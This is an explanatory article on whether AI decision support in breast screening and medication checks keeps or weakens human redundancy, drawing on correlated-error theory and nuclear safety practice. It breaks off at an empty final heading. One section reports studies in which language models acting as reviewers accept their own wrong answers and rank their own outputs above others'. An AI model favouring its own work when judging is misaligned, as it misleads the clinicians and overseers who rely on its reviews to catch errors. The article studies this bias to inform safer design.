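# AI in clinical safety nets: can decision support add capability without removing human redundancy?

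## What is a clinical safety net, and where does AI enter it?

A clinical safety net is the set of checks meant to catch a clinical error before it harms a patient. Hospitals and screening programmes have long relied mostly on people for these checks. A second reader looks at the same X-ray, a pharmacist goes over a prescription, and a physicist reviews a radiotherapy plan before treatment starts. Much of the protection comes from human redundancy, meaning that more than one person is able and in a position to catch the same error. Software that applies fixed rules has been part of the checks for some time. Hospitals and screening programmes are now also using artificial intelligence (AI), mostly systems that have learned from large numbers of past cases, alongside the people who do the checks or sometimes in place of one of them.

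General practitioners use "safety-netting" to mean telling a patient which symptoms to come back for, and how soon. This safeguard is separate from the checks that clinicians make on one another's work.

### One mammogram

The NHS in England invites women aged 50 to 70 to breast screening every three years. Staff take X-ray images of each breast, called mammograms, and a first reader (a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer) decides whether anything on them warrants further tests. A second reader then reads the same images. *Breast screening* (2024), the NHS guidance on image reading, requires this double reading and requires every reader to report at least 5,000 cases a year to stay in practice. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* also favour double over single reading. In the United States, a single reader is the norm, according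 to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023).

The second reader sometimes knows the first reader's opinion. The English screening software lets a service hide that opinion, which is called blind reading, although accompanying paperwork can reveal it. In the Scottish service that de Vries and colleagues studied, second readers started blind and could then choose to see the first opinion. They agreed more often with first readers more experienced than themselves, which suggests that some of them were relying on their colleague's judgement. De Vries and colleagues found no sign that this harmed the service's results, but they had no data on cancers found between screens.

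If neither reader sees anything of concern, the woman returns to routine screening. If they disagree, the images go to arbitration, where a third reader or a small panel decides. Some services also arbitrate when the woman has reported a symptom or, to limit unnecessary call-backs, when both readers want further tests. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, reviewed two years of arbitration at one unit. The panel called back 312 of the 815 women whose readers had disagreed, and 40 of those called back had cancer.

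Recall means calling a woman back for further tests. Under the NHS's *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment*, she has more imaging, a clinical examination and, if needed, a needle biopsy. Most recalled women do not have cancer; in the Scottish data, 3,642 recalls led to 712 cancers. The further tests can correct a mistaken recall, but nobody rechecks a mistaken all-clear. When both readers miss a tumour, the arbitrator never sees the images. The NHS guidance therefore treats arbitration as a way to reduce false alarms rather than to find more cancers.

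### How to tell whether the net works

Two proportions describe how well a screen sorts people:

- Sensitivity is the number of women with cancer whom the screen picks out, divided by all the screened women who have cancer.
- Specificity is the number of women without cancer whom the screen correctly leaves alone, divided by all the screened women who do not have it.

A reader who recalls more women will usually raise sensitivity and lower specificity. Dutch figures in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* illustrate this trade-off when both readers are human. Across 99,013 screens, the first radiologist recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second radiologist, reading blind, added 612 recalls, of which 82 were cancers and 530 were false alarms. Specificity therefore fell from roughly 97.6% to 97.1%, counting every woman without a screen-detected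 cancer as healthy.

Half a percentage point matters because cancer is rare among screened women. The UK NSC, the committee that advises on screening in Britain, reports that the English programme screened 1.82 million women in 2018–19 and found cancer in 15,285, or about one in 120. A one-point change in specificity would therefore change the number of women called back unnecessarily by about 18,000. The committee also says screening programmes miss 15% to 35% of cancers, either through error or because the tumour does not show on the image. If that range held for England that year, screening missed cancer in between about 2,700 and 8,200 women.

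Some of those women are later diagnosed with an interval cancer, which is a cancer found after a negative screen and before the next screen is due. An interval cancer does not necessarily mean that someone made a mistake, since a tumour can grow from nothing visible in three years, but these cases are the closest a programme has to a count of its misses. Services review the earlier images, and according to the NHS document *Breast screening reporting classification and monitoring of interval cancers*, doing so has made readers better at spotting small cancers. A programme learns its recall rate within weeks but its interval cancer rate only after years, so a change that weakens the safety net can look like a success in the meantime.

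### One prescription

Medicines have a different safety net. Suppose a hospital doctor orders a penicillin for a patient who is allergic to it. The prescribing software compares the order with the allergies, doses and other drugs on the patient's record, and warns of any conflict. A pharmacist then reviews the order. Before giving the drug, a nurse checks the patient's name, the drug and the dose at the bedside and asks about allergies. An alert patient may also object. These layers are common, though the details vary between hospitals.

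Unlike the two readers in double reading, the checkers in these layers look at different things. The pharmacist can catch the doctor's wrong choice of drug but can't see a nurse walk to the wrong bed. The layers can also fail together. If nobody recorded the allergy, the software gives no warning, and the pharmacist can't spot the problem from the same record. Only the nurse's question to the patient then draws on a separate source of information.

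The software in this example follows rules that people wrote in advance. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes such systems as predictable and generally effective at reducing error, though they sometimes introduce hazards. Learned systems are harder to inspect, and they can still give confident answers about patients unlike any in their training data.

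With either sort of software, clinicians can go wrong in two new ways. An error of omission is missing a problem that the software did not flag, as when a pharmacist who is used to seeing a warning for every allergy takes the lack of one as clearance. An error of commission is acting on the software's wrong advice, as when a doctor accepts a suggested dose calculated from an outdated body weight. The two are hard to tell apart when an AI calls a case normal, because the failure to flag a problem is then also wrong advice. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review of how radiologists and AI work together, counts it as an omission when an AI wrongly suggests downgrading a finding that the radiologist had right.

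### Five places for an AI

An AI can enter these nets at five points, and the human checks that remain depend on which one a hospital picks.

The most cautious option is to add an AI check after the human work is complete. In mammography, two people read the images as before, and if both pass them but the AI score is suspicious, an arbitrator reviews them. Every existing human check stays, and some women get an additional one. The review describes a similar design for general radiology, in which software compares the radiologist's finished report with the AI's findings and raises an alert only where they conflict. These designs add work, since every reader is still needed and someone has to deal with the false alarms.

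An AI can instead assist during the human's work, marking suspicious areas or showing a score while the reader is still deciding. The number of people stays the same, but the AI's output now influences each person's opinion, and two readers who see the same marks may make the same mistake. It therefore matters whether readers form an opinion before they see the output. *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of a language model in diagnosis, compared doctors who could consult the model from the outset with doctors who had to write down their own answers before seeing the model's, so the second group's first answers were independent of it.

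Replacing one human reader with AI is a bigger step. One person reads the mammogram, AI provides the second reading, and a human arbitrator settles any disagreement. One human still looks at every image and another looks at disputed cases, but no second human checks images that the reader and the AI both consider normal. In a milder version, which the radiology review calls the supporting reader, the AI result counts as the second opinion only when it matches the first reader's. Otherwise, a second human reads the case.

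The same use of AI can be an addition or a replacement, depending on what it is compared with. EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) is a British trial that plans to include 660,000 women. The University of Warwick's *Information for the public* describes one arm of the trial as using AI after the NHS expert, to look for cancers the expert might have missed. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), lists the same arm among its objectives as replacing the second reader with AI. Both descriptions are accurate, because the AI adds a check to the work of a single reader but takes the place of one of the two people who read each woman's images today. Experts who advised NICE, the body that assesses treatments and technologies for the NHS, also differed on this point. In NICE's *Expert comments*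 on mammography AI, one regarded the technology as an addition to standard care, while another thought it could replace part of that care if it read images independently.

EDITH's other experimental arm uses AI in the fourth place, triage, where a score decides how many people read a case. The AI processes the images first, and those with a low score go to one human reader and those with a high score to two. All readers know the AI result. Disagreements and all cases with a very high score go to arbitration. At least one person therefore sees every image. According to the ISRCTN entry, at least two human experts will make the final decisions about cancer detection, but under the pathway it describes, this can apply only to women flagged by a reader or the AI. If a woman has a low score and her single reader finds nothing, she is cleared on one person's opinion. Recruitment has begun in Cambridgeshire,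 according to *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, Zhang Jiawei's (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

Some hospitals use the word "triage" for software that only reorders the queue so that radiologists see suspected brain haemorrhages sooner. Every human check remains, though other patients may wait longer.

If triage goes further and nobody reads the low-scoring images, the AI alone decides the result those patients receive. A woman who is recalled still sees clinicians at the assessment clinic, but a woman wrongly given the all-clear has only her own symptoms and the next screening round to rely on. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that the radiology researcher Pranav Rajpurkar has proposed a partial form of this arrangement, in which AI reads the cases on which it is confident and clinicians read the rest, seeing AI output only when they are unsure. This scheme depends heavily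 on the AI's confidence being justified. Challen and colleagues argue that a system with low confidence or too little information should decline to answer, and they note that not every learning method produces an estimate of confidence.

Guideline panels have started to treat these places separately. The European Commission guidelines, as they stood in July 2026, suggest AI support for two human readers and suggest against a single reader with AI support, though the panel rates the evidence for both as very low certainty. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening*, new Italian guidelines go further by suggesting that AI be used to select which mammograms get one reader and which get two. They also suggest adding AI after double reading, but advise against replacing the second reader outright. The distinction is a fine one, because triage also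 removes the second reader from many cases.

### An accurate tool in a weaker net

A developer can measure an AI's sensitivity and specificity on stored images with known outcomes. These figures describe only the tool, but a patient's safety depends on the whole chain, including the people in it, so an accurate tool can still leave the chain no safer.

This can happen because people check less. Challen and colleagues use the term "automation bias" for the habit of accepting a system's guidance and no longer looking for further evidence. They also describe "automation complacency", in which people who expect a reliable system to be right are less likely to catch its errors. If a reader searches less thoroughly because the AI is there, some cancers the reader would have found alone will be missed when the AI misses them too. Patients are better off only if the extra cancers the AI finds outweigh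 those losses.

The other way is that managers cut the posts. Saving staff time is a large part of the appeal. In *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*, the UK government presented EDITH as a way to have one specialist read each mammogram instead of two, which could free hundreds of radiologists and other staff to see more patients. The Italian panel's supporters similarly point out that many regions lack the radiologists to offer screening to every eligible age group. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the British trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

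The staffing argument is a serious one, because patients also come to harm while they wait for a scan or a biopsy, and a radiologist can't do either while reading normal mammograms. AI could replace the second reader without leaving women worse protected if it caught as many of the first reader's misses as a second person would and added few false alarms. That depends less on the AI's average accuracy than on whether it tends to miss the same cancers as the remaining reader.

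## When do two checks catch more errors than one?

An error gets past two checks only if both of them miss it. For two checks A and B, the chance of that happening is:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

The last term equals B's ordinary miss rate only if the checks are independent, meaning that A's miss makes B neither more nor less likely to miss the same cancer. Two independent readers who each miss a quarter of cancers would jointly miss one in 16, or about 6%. Independence is probably uncommon in medicine. A cancer that one radiologist has missed is usually harder to see than most, so a second radiologist will miss more than a quarter of such cancers. In the extreme case, B misses everything that A missed, and the second check takes up time without catching any more cancers.

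Correlation measures how far a pair of checks is from independence. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when the two checks miss exactly the same cases. If A misses a fraction *a* of errors, B misses a fraction *b*, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, then:

P(both miss) = *a* × *b* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from failing on the same cases. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) apply this formula to pairs of language models and show how much the overlap can vary for the same accuracy figures. Two checks that miss 10% and 5% of errors will both miss 0.5% if they are independent, but they could both miss as many as 5%. Engineers call a difference between two checks "diversity" when it makes them fail on different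 cases and so lowers the correlation.

### A thousand cancers

Suppose that 1,000 screened women have cancer and that two human readers each miss 25% of the cancers. For simplicity, this example ignores arbitration and assumes that a woman gets her diagnosis if either reader flags her. Independent readers would both miss about 63 cancers. If their misses had a correlation of 0.4, they would both miss about 138, so the second reader would miss 55% of the cancers that the first reader missed.

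If the second reader is replaced by an AI that misses 20% of cancers, and its misses have a correlation of 0.2 with the human's, the two together miss about 85 cancers, 53 fewer than the two humans. About a third of this gain comes from the AI's better accuracy, and the rest comes from the lower correlation between its misses and the human's.

So the more accurate tool isn't always the better second check. An AI that missed 30% of cancers, more than either human, would still reduce the joint misses to about 115 if the correlation stayed at 0.2. An AI that missed only 20% but had a correlation of 0.6 with the human would leave 154, which is worse than keeping the second human.

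These figures hold only if the human reader is as careful as before. In the first version of the example, the AI misses 200 cancers and the human misses 85 of those, or 42%. If complacency raises that share to 69%, both miss 138 cancers and the gain disappears. The reader's sensitivity would have fallen only from 75% to about 70%. For someone who reads 5,000 mammograms a year, the minimum in England, that means missing two or three more cancers annually, which would be very hard to distinguish from chance.

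If either reader can trigger a recall, diversity also increases the number of healthy women recalled, because the two readers raise false alarms about different women. Arbitration limits these recalls, although an arbitrator can also dismiss a real cancer that only one reader saw.

### Why separate readers miss the same cancers

Two readers can miss the same cancers without influencing each other. Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 cancers are easy to see and 300 are hard, and that each reader misses 7% of the easy ones and 67% of the hard ones. Each then misses 49 easy and 201 hard cancers, or 250 in all. Even if the readers' misses are independent within each group, both readers will miss about 3 easy cancers and 135 hard ones, again 138 in total. The correlation of 0.4 comes entirely from the mixture of easy and hard cases. Removing this overlap would take a second reader, human or machine,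 who finds different cancers hard, because blind reading only stops the readers from influencing each other.

Two checks can also fail together when a single cause defeats both, which is called a common-cause failure. If the breast was badly positioned for the X-ray, both readers get the same poor image. The unrecorded penicillin allergy is another example. A better second checker may not help in these cases, which need a separate source of information, such as a repeat image. Some common causes are also too rare to appear in a trial. A faulty software update could impair an AI that had performed well for years, and a correlation measured before the update would not reflect the fault. Nuclear and aviation engineers have developed rules for separating safeguards so that one cause is less likely to defeat them all.

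### A reader and a machine as one system

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), at City University in London, applied this reasoning to breast screening in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*. They studied a program that put marks, called prompts, on suspicious areas of a mammogram. They treated the reader and the program as a single system with two fallible parts, whereas most evaluations compared readers with and without such a tool.

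Their approach came from research on software diversity. In safety-critical computing, separate teams sometimes write programs for the same task, hoping the programs will fail on different inputs. The theory of such systems shows that the programs may still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others for every team.

In the simpler of Strigini and colleagues' two models, the reader examines the images alone and only then looks at the program's prompts. The pair misses a cancer only if both the reader and the program miss it. The probability of this is the product of their average miss rates plus a covariance, which is large when the cases that are hard for the reader are also hard for the program. Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers would follow this procedure, because a reader who already has the prompts may well look at everything together.

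Their second model therefore allows the prompts to influence the reader in any way at all. It asks how often the reader misses a cancer when the program has marked it correctly and how often when it hasn't, and it does so separately for each class of case. They illustrated this with invented but realistic numbers:

| | Easy cancers (90%) | Difficult cancers (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Program misses | 7% | 41% |
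| Reader misses when the program is right | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses when the program is wrong | 18% | 90% |

This reader misses 18.9% of cancers overall. Making the program ten times less likely to miss the easy cancers lowers that only to 18.7%, because the reader's decisions on those cases hardly depend on the prompts. The same improvement on the difficult cancers, which are only a tenth of the total, lowers it to 17.1%. Even with a perfect program, this reader would still miss 16.6%, and only a change in how the reader works could lower that. Strigini and colleagues add that the prediction holds only for small improvements, since readers might become less attentive as the program got better.

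In *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) later analysed data from a British trial in which 50 readers each judged 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, with and without the program's prompts. Without the prompts, readers missed 14% of the cancers that the program had marked correctly and 57% of those it had got wrong. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.43 between the program's misses and the readers' misses, which is about the same as between the two humans in the worked example.

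Alberdi and colleagues suggested tuning such software towards the cancers that readers tend to miss, even if its average accuracy stayed the same. The program they studied dates from around 2000, and the test set contained far more cancers than real screening does. The figure of 0.43 is therefore weak evidence about current AI, whose overlap with human readers has to be measured in current screening programmes.

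### How much a second human reader adds

The Dutch screening data allow a rough check on the human side of the example. The first radiologist found 616 cancers, and the second added 82. Calculating how often the second reader missed what the first had missed also requires the number of cancers that neither found. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports 162 interval cancers in the two years after screening, and 6 other cancers found because the staff who took the images had raised a concern.

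If all of those cancers were visible on the mammograms, the first reader missed 250 of 866, and the second reader missed 168 of those 250, or 67%. The 67% is an upper limit because some interval cancers can't be seen at screening. If only half of them were visible, the second reader missed about 51% of the cancers the first reader missed. If both readers miss the same number of cancers overall, the correlation between their misses is about 0.54 in the first case and 0.38 in the second, so the 0.4 in the worked example is a reasonable guess for human pairs.

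The second reader thus raised the number of cancers found by 13%, although the benefit to patients may be smaller. Of the invasive tumours that only the second reader found, 59% were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those that the first reader found. Some of these slow-growing cancers might never have caused harm. The researchers also point out that radiologists may read differently when they know a colleague will read after them. If the first readers were relying on that colleague, the figures overstate what a second reader adds to a fully careful first one. Posso and colleagues, whose work the Dutch paper cites, found 4.2 to 4.8 cancers per 1,000 screens with single reading and 4.6 to 5.2 with double reading, a difference that was not statistically significant.

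Results also depend on who the second reader is. In another Dutch study, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, eight radiologists worked in 28 different pairs. Double reading with a consensus discussion raised average sensitivity from 63.9% to 68.6%, or 37 additional cancers. The two breast specialists in the group accounted for 25 of those. The consensus discussion also dismissed one cancer that the first reader had flagged, and it later turned up as an interval cancer.

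### Two nurses, one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a drug before one of them gives it. In an independent check, the second nurse checks the drug, dose and patient without help from the first. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by reading out the dose and asking for agreement.

Primed checks are far more common than independent ones. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of them. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of those doses (1%) and a primed check for 92.5%. Where policy required a double check, the researchers found no significant link between double-checking and fewer errors. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107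 hours for every 1,000 doses.

When nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it, the odds of an error were about 29% lower than for single-checked doses. Perhaps people check more thoroughly when they have a reason to be worried. But this was an observational study, and nurses who ask for an optional check may be more careful in general or have more time. The study included only 36 independent checks, so it provides almost no evidence on whether independence itself would reduce errors.

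Other evidence is limited and mixed. A systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), identified 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of the three found a significant association between double-checking and fewer errors, another found none, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 measured changes in harm to patients. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single checks, but the researchers questioned whether so small a difference mattered clinically.

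Simulation studies of double-checking have had mixed results. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that double checks identified more errors than single checks. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, staff could still have stopped 29 errors at the double check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, nurses checked the incorrect step without noticing the mistake. Two people can evidently catch more errors than one in a simulation designed to test checking, but the second check may catch none under the pressure of an emergency.

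Checks lose their independence mostly for practical reasons. In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies and listed interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a free second nurse. They also noted that each nurse may leave the responsibility to the other, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, one nurse saw no point in repeating the whole process for an unchanged dose because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Skipping the repeat is a sensible way to save time on most days, but it offers no protection when something has changed. Zhao and colleagues recommend that hospitals require independent checks only where the risk is higher, and provide enough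 staff and time to do them.

### When both checks are AI

Correlated failure also affects AI tools that check each other. If a hospital uses one language model to draft a clinical note and another to review it, and the two have similar weaknesses, the second will tend to miss the first's mistakes.

Language models have similar weaknesses. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore share a larger proportion of their remaining errors.

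Two papers from 2026 also report that AI models tend to make similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among them scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. A correlation between the sizes of forecasting errors isn't directly comparable with one between missed cancers, but the higher figure for models suggests that two models may be a less varied pair than two people.

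Buying the second model from another company helps less than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models judge whether claims were true. In readings of the models' internal activity, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 when they came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% for same-family pairs and only slightly lower, 8.9%, for different-family pairs. With a second way of taking the readings, it was slightly higher for different-family pairs. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, and the rest followed from each model's own error rate. The drop in correlation was also half the size assumed in the example of 1,000 cancers.

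Adding more models also has a limit, because all of them can fail on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2%), compared with the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, but the gap is what one would expect if some problems make every model fail for a common reason. A hospital that measured overlap only between pairs of tools could therefore underestimate how often all of them fail together.

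In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six small open models questions about medical images, then had each model judge in a fresh session whether its own answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71% of the wrong answers. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high.

When Jin and colleagues hid a model's wrong answers and had it solve the same questions again, it reached the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. The second attempt was procedurally independent of the first, but the model found the same images hard. In a more targeted check, the model had to name a visible feature that would distinguish its answer from a rival one, then look for that feature without knowing which answer was being tested. This lowered the share of wrong answers accepted by 14.6 percentage points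 compared with the best method that only hid the answer.

Larger and newer models also favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models from four developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by 1.22 positions on average. This preference is a poor quality in a reviewer, though it is not the same as missing an error. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) attributes such bias partly to similar training data and shared gaps in knowledge within a model family, which can make the models' output look better than it is.

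Failures can also be shared across institutions. If many hospitals use the same model, each may see an acceptable error rate while the errors fall on the same kinds of patient everywhere. A patient who seeks a second opinion at another hospital may then get the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues simulated a comparable problem in hiring, in which 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When every employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, about 20% of them got no interview anywhere. With unrelated rankings, almost everyone would have got at least one. Some of that overlap is legitimate, since several models may correctly agree that an applicant is unsuitable. In medicine, the corresponding worry is that every hospital's software will classify a patient with an unusual form of a disease as healthy.

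## What have nuclear power and aviation learned about layered checks?

Long before hospitals had AI, nuclear engineers had to plan for failures that could disable several safeguards at once. Their approach, defence in depth, uses successive layers of protection arranged so that one failure does not defeat them all. Airlines also combine equipment, procedures and people, including two pilots who check each other. Both industries have had accidents in which several safeguards failed together, and people in both have argued over whether adding another safeguard or another person always helps.

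### Five levels of defence

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose safety standards many countries follow, divides defence in depth into five levels. Yllera (2017), in *Assessment of Defence in Depth*, dates the scheme to 1988, two years after the Chernobyl accident. INSAG's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by the agency's expert advisers, sets it out roughly as follows:

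| Level | Aim | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults and abnormal operation | Cautious design, high-quality construction and operation |
| 2 | Detect faults and return the plant to normal | Control and monitoring systems |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Safety systems, such as emergency cooling, and accident procedures |
| 4 | Limit a severe accident that goes beyond those plans | Additional equipment and accident management |
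| 5 | Protect the public after a release of radioactive material | Emergency response outside the plant |

Each level acts when the one before it fails, so the scheme depends on the levels failing independently. In 2016 guidance, the IAEA suggested that a reactor should need its main level 3 systems no more than once in 100 years, and that those systems should fail no more than once in 1,000 to 10,000 demands. If level 3 fails independently of the levels before it, they will all fail together at most once in 100,000 to 1,000,000 years of operation.

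Nobody could confirm such a figure by watching reactors. INSAG points out that with several independent levels, each needs only moderate reliability, which operators can measure from experience. If there are fewer levels, or they depend on each other, each must be far more reliable, and there is hardly any data to prove that it is.

The IAEA's design standard, *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, therefore requires the levels to be independent "as far as is practicable". In practice, according to the 2016 guidance, most reactor designs use the same emergency shutdown system at levels 2 and 3.

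Under the standard, a plant may not keep running with one level missing just because the others remain. A screening programme that dropped its second reader because arbitration and further tests remained would be relying on the same reasoning. The standard does allow new methods, but designers must first show that a departure from established practice is safe, for example through tests with pass criteria, and then monitor it in service.

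Within a level, designers apply the single-failure criterion, which requires a group of safety equipment to still do its job if any one part fails. If one pump is enough to cool the reactor, the plant needs at least two. A part that acts when it shouldn't also counts as failed. The criterion covers only one failure at a time, so two identical pumps in the same room could satisfy it even though a single fire might destroy both. INSAG lists walls and distance as protection against hazards such as fire, and diversity as protection against design or maintenance mistakes that identical machines would share.

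According to IAEA training slides, even when the levels of protection are independent of each other, duplicates within a level must be independent too. Two people reading the same mammogram are more like duplicate pumps than successive levels, because they do the same job with the same images. The successive checks on a prescription are closer to levels.

### One flood at Fukushima

INSAG warned in 1996 that a single fire, flood or earthquake could both cause an accident and disable the means of dealing with it. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan from the electricity grid. The three operating reactors shut down as intended, and diesel generators started to power the cooling. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site. The operator had planned for a tsunami of about 6 metres.

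Only one of the plant's 13 diesel generators kept working. Two others were cooled by air instead of seawater and stayed dry, but the flood ruined the electrical panels that distributed their power. It also knocked out the batteries at two of the three reactors, so staff there lost their instruments and lighting. The fuel in all three reactors melted.

The flood thus disabled the level 3 cooling and many of the instruments staff needed for level 4. Earthquake damage to roads and communications hampered the evacuation, which belongs to level 5. The spare generators protected well against mechanical breakdown but not against water. According to the IAEA guidance, the accident and the safety reviews that followed in several countries revealed weaknesses in how some plants had applied defence in depth.

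The design standard also requires that no failure in a support service, such as the power supply, can disable duplicate safety equipment at the same time. In a hospital, a prescribing alert, a pharmacist and an AI reviewer may all depend on one medication list, and a network failure could cut all three off from it.

### Holes that line up

James Reason, a British psychologist, gave the best-known account of how accidents get past layered defences in *Human Error* (1990) and later works. He compared each defence to a slice of Swiss cheese, with holes that represent its weaknesses. Some are mistakes made on the day, and others result from earlier decisions about design, staffing or training. An error causes harm only when the holes in every slice line up.

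The Swiss cheese model has encouraged investigators to look beyond the last person who made a mistake. It is hard to test as a theory, because anyone can draw the holes in the right places after an accident. It also leaves open whether the holes line up by chance or because of a shared cause. At Fukushima, a single flood defeated several layers of protection, and more layers with the same weakness would have added little.

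### Can more checkers make a system less safe?

After the September 2001 attacks, American experts called for more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding people can backfire, and warned that more guards could increase the danger.

An added component can introduce a fault that destroys the whole system. A second engine lets an aircraft survive the loss of the first, but each additional engine is another that might catch fire. Similarly, an extra guard might secretly work for the attackers. People may also shirk because each expects someone else to do the job. Finally, an organisation that feels safer may take greater risks, which offset the extra protection.

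In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) gives the example of Genesis, a NASA spacecraft that crashed on its return to Earth, apparently because switches were installed upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman guesses that the large number of reviewers made the fault harder to catch, but they may instead have lacked the information they needed. NASA's investigators later found that the team had dropped a test that would have revealed the fault and had compared drawings instead. Norman adds that the most dedicated workers bypass safety measures that slow them down, for instance by propping open locked doors.

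In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) accepted that guards affect one another's work but pointed out that no public data showed how much. Sagan had illustrated shirking with a guard who is 75% effective alone, assuming that each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn tried milder assumptions, in which each extra guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. The table shows the results, assuming that guards fail independently and that the force fails only if every guard does.

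| Guards | Minus 15 points each | Times 0.85 each | Times 0.95 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The results for large forces depend almost entirely on the assumption, but the second guard helps in all three versions. Two guards would do worse than one only if working together cut each one's effectiveness from 75% to below 50%, although a smaller drop would be enough if they also tended to fail against the same attacks. Shirking therefore reduces the benefit a programme can expect from a second reader, but only extreme shirking would be a reason to use just one.

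Bunn also described how having more staff can help. A site with enough staff can require two people to be present for any dangerous task, and guards who think they can win are less likely to run away. But managers who add guards by lengthening shifts or lowering hiring standards may end up with worse guards. Bunn cited some evidence that both had happened at American nuclear plants after 2001. A hospital that orders more double checks without adding nurses takes a similar risk.

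Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation. Infiltration by attackers made security worse as the guard force grew, and shirking aggravated the problem. Greater risk-taking did not make the system backfire by itself, but it left less margin for other failures. The simulation relies on assumed relationships, including a supervision capacity that stays fixed as guards are added, so it shows that Sagan's argument is coherent but not how often these failures happen. Ghaffarzadegan also notes that a fault in a duplicate part is hard to detect while the system keeps working. Similarly, if a colleague regularly catches a reader's misses, the reader may not find out unless the service reports them back.

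### Overlapping checks that worked

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had reached a more hopeful view in the 1980s. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, where crews land jets on a short, crowded deck with few serious accidents for the risks they take. Several people follow each landing from different positions and listen to one another over shared channels, so someone is likely to notice a mistake. Even the most junior sailor on deck has a duty to halt operations if they see a danger. The researchers called such places high-reliability organisations and found similar habits in air traffic control and at a nuclear power plant.

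Overlapping human checks seem to work in nuclear power and aviation because the checkers see different things, must speak up and constantly practise together. A nurse confirming a dose that a colleague has just read aloud may have none of these advantages. Shirking can be prevented, but that takes a lot of people and training.

But the Berkeley group chose organisations with good records and did not show that accident-prone ones lacked the same habits. Sagan replied with *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of close calls involving American nuclear weapons. He conceded, though, in a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, that the military had managed the task "with more success than we should have reasonably expected".

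### Automation that warns and automation that flies

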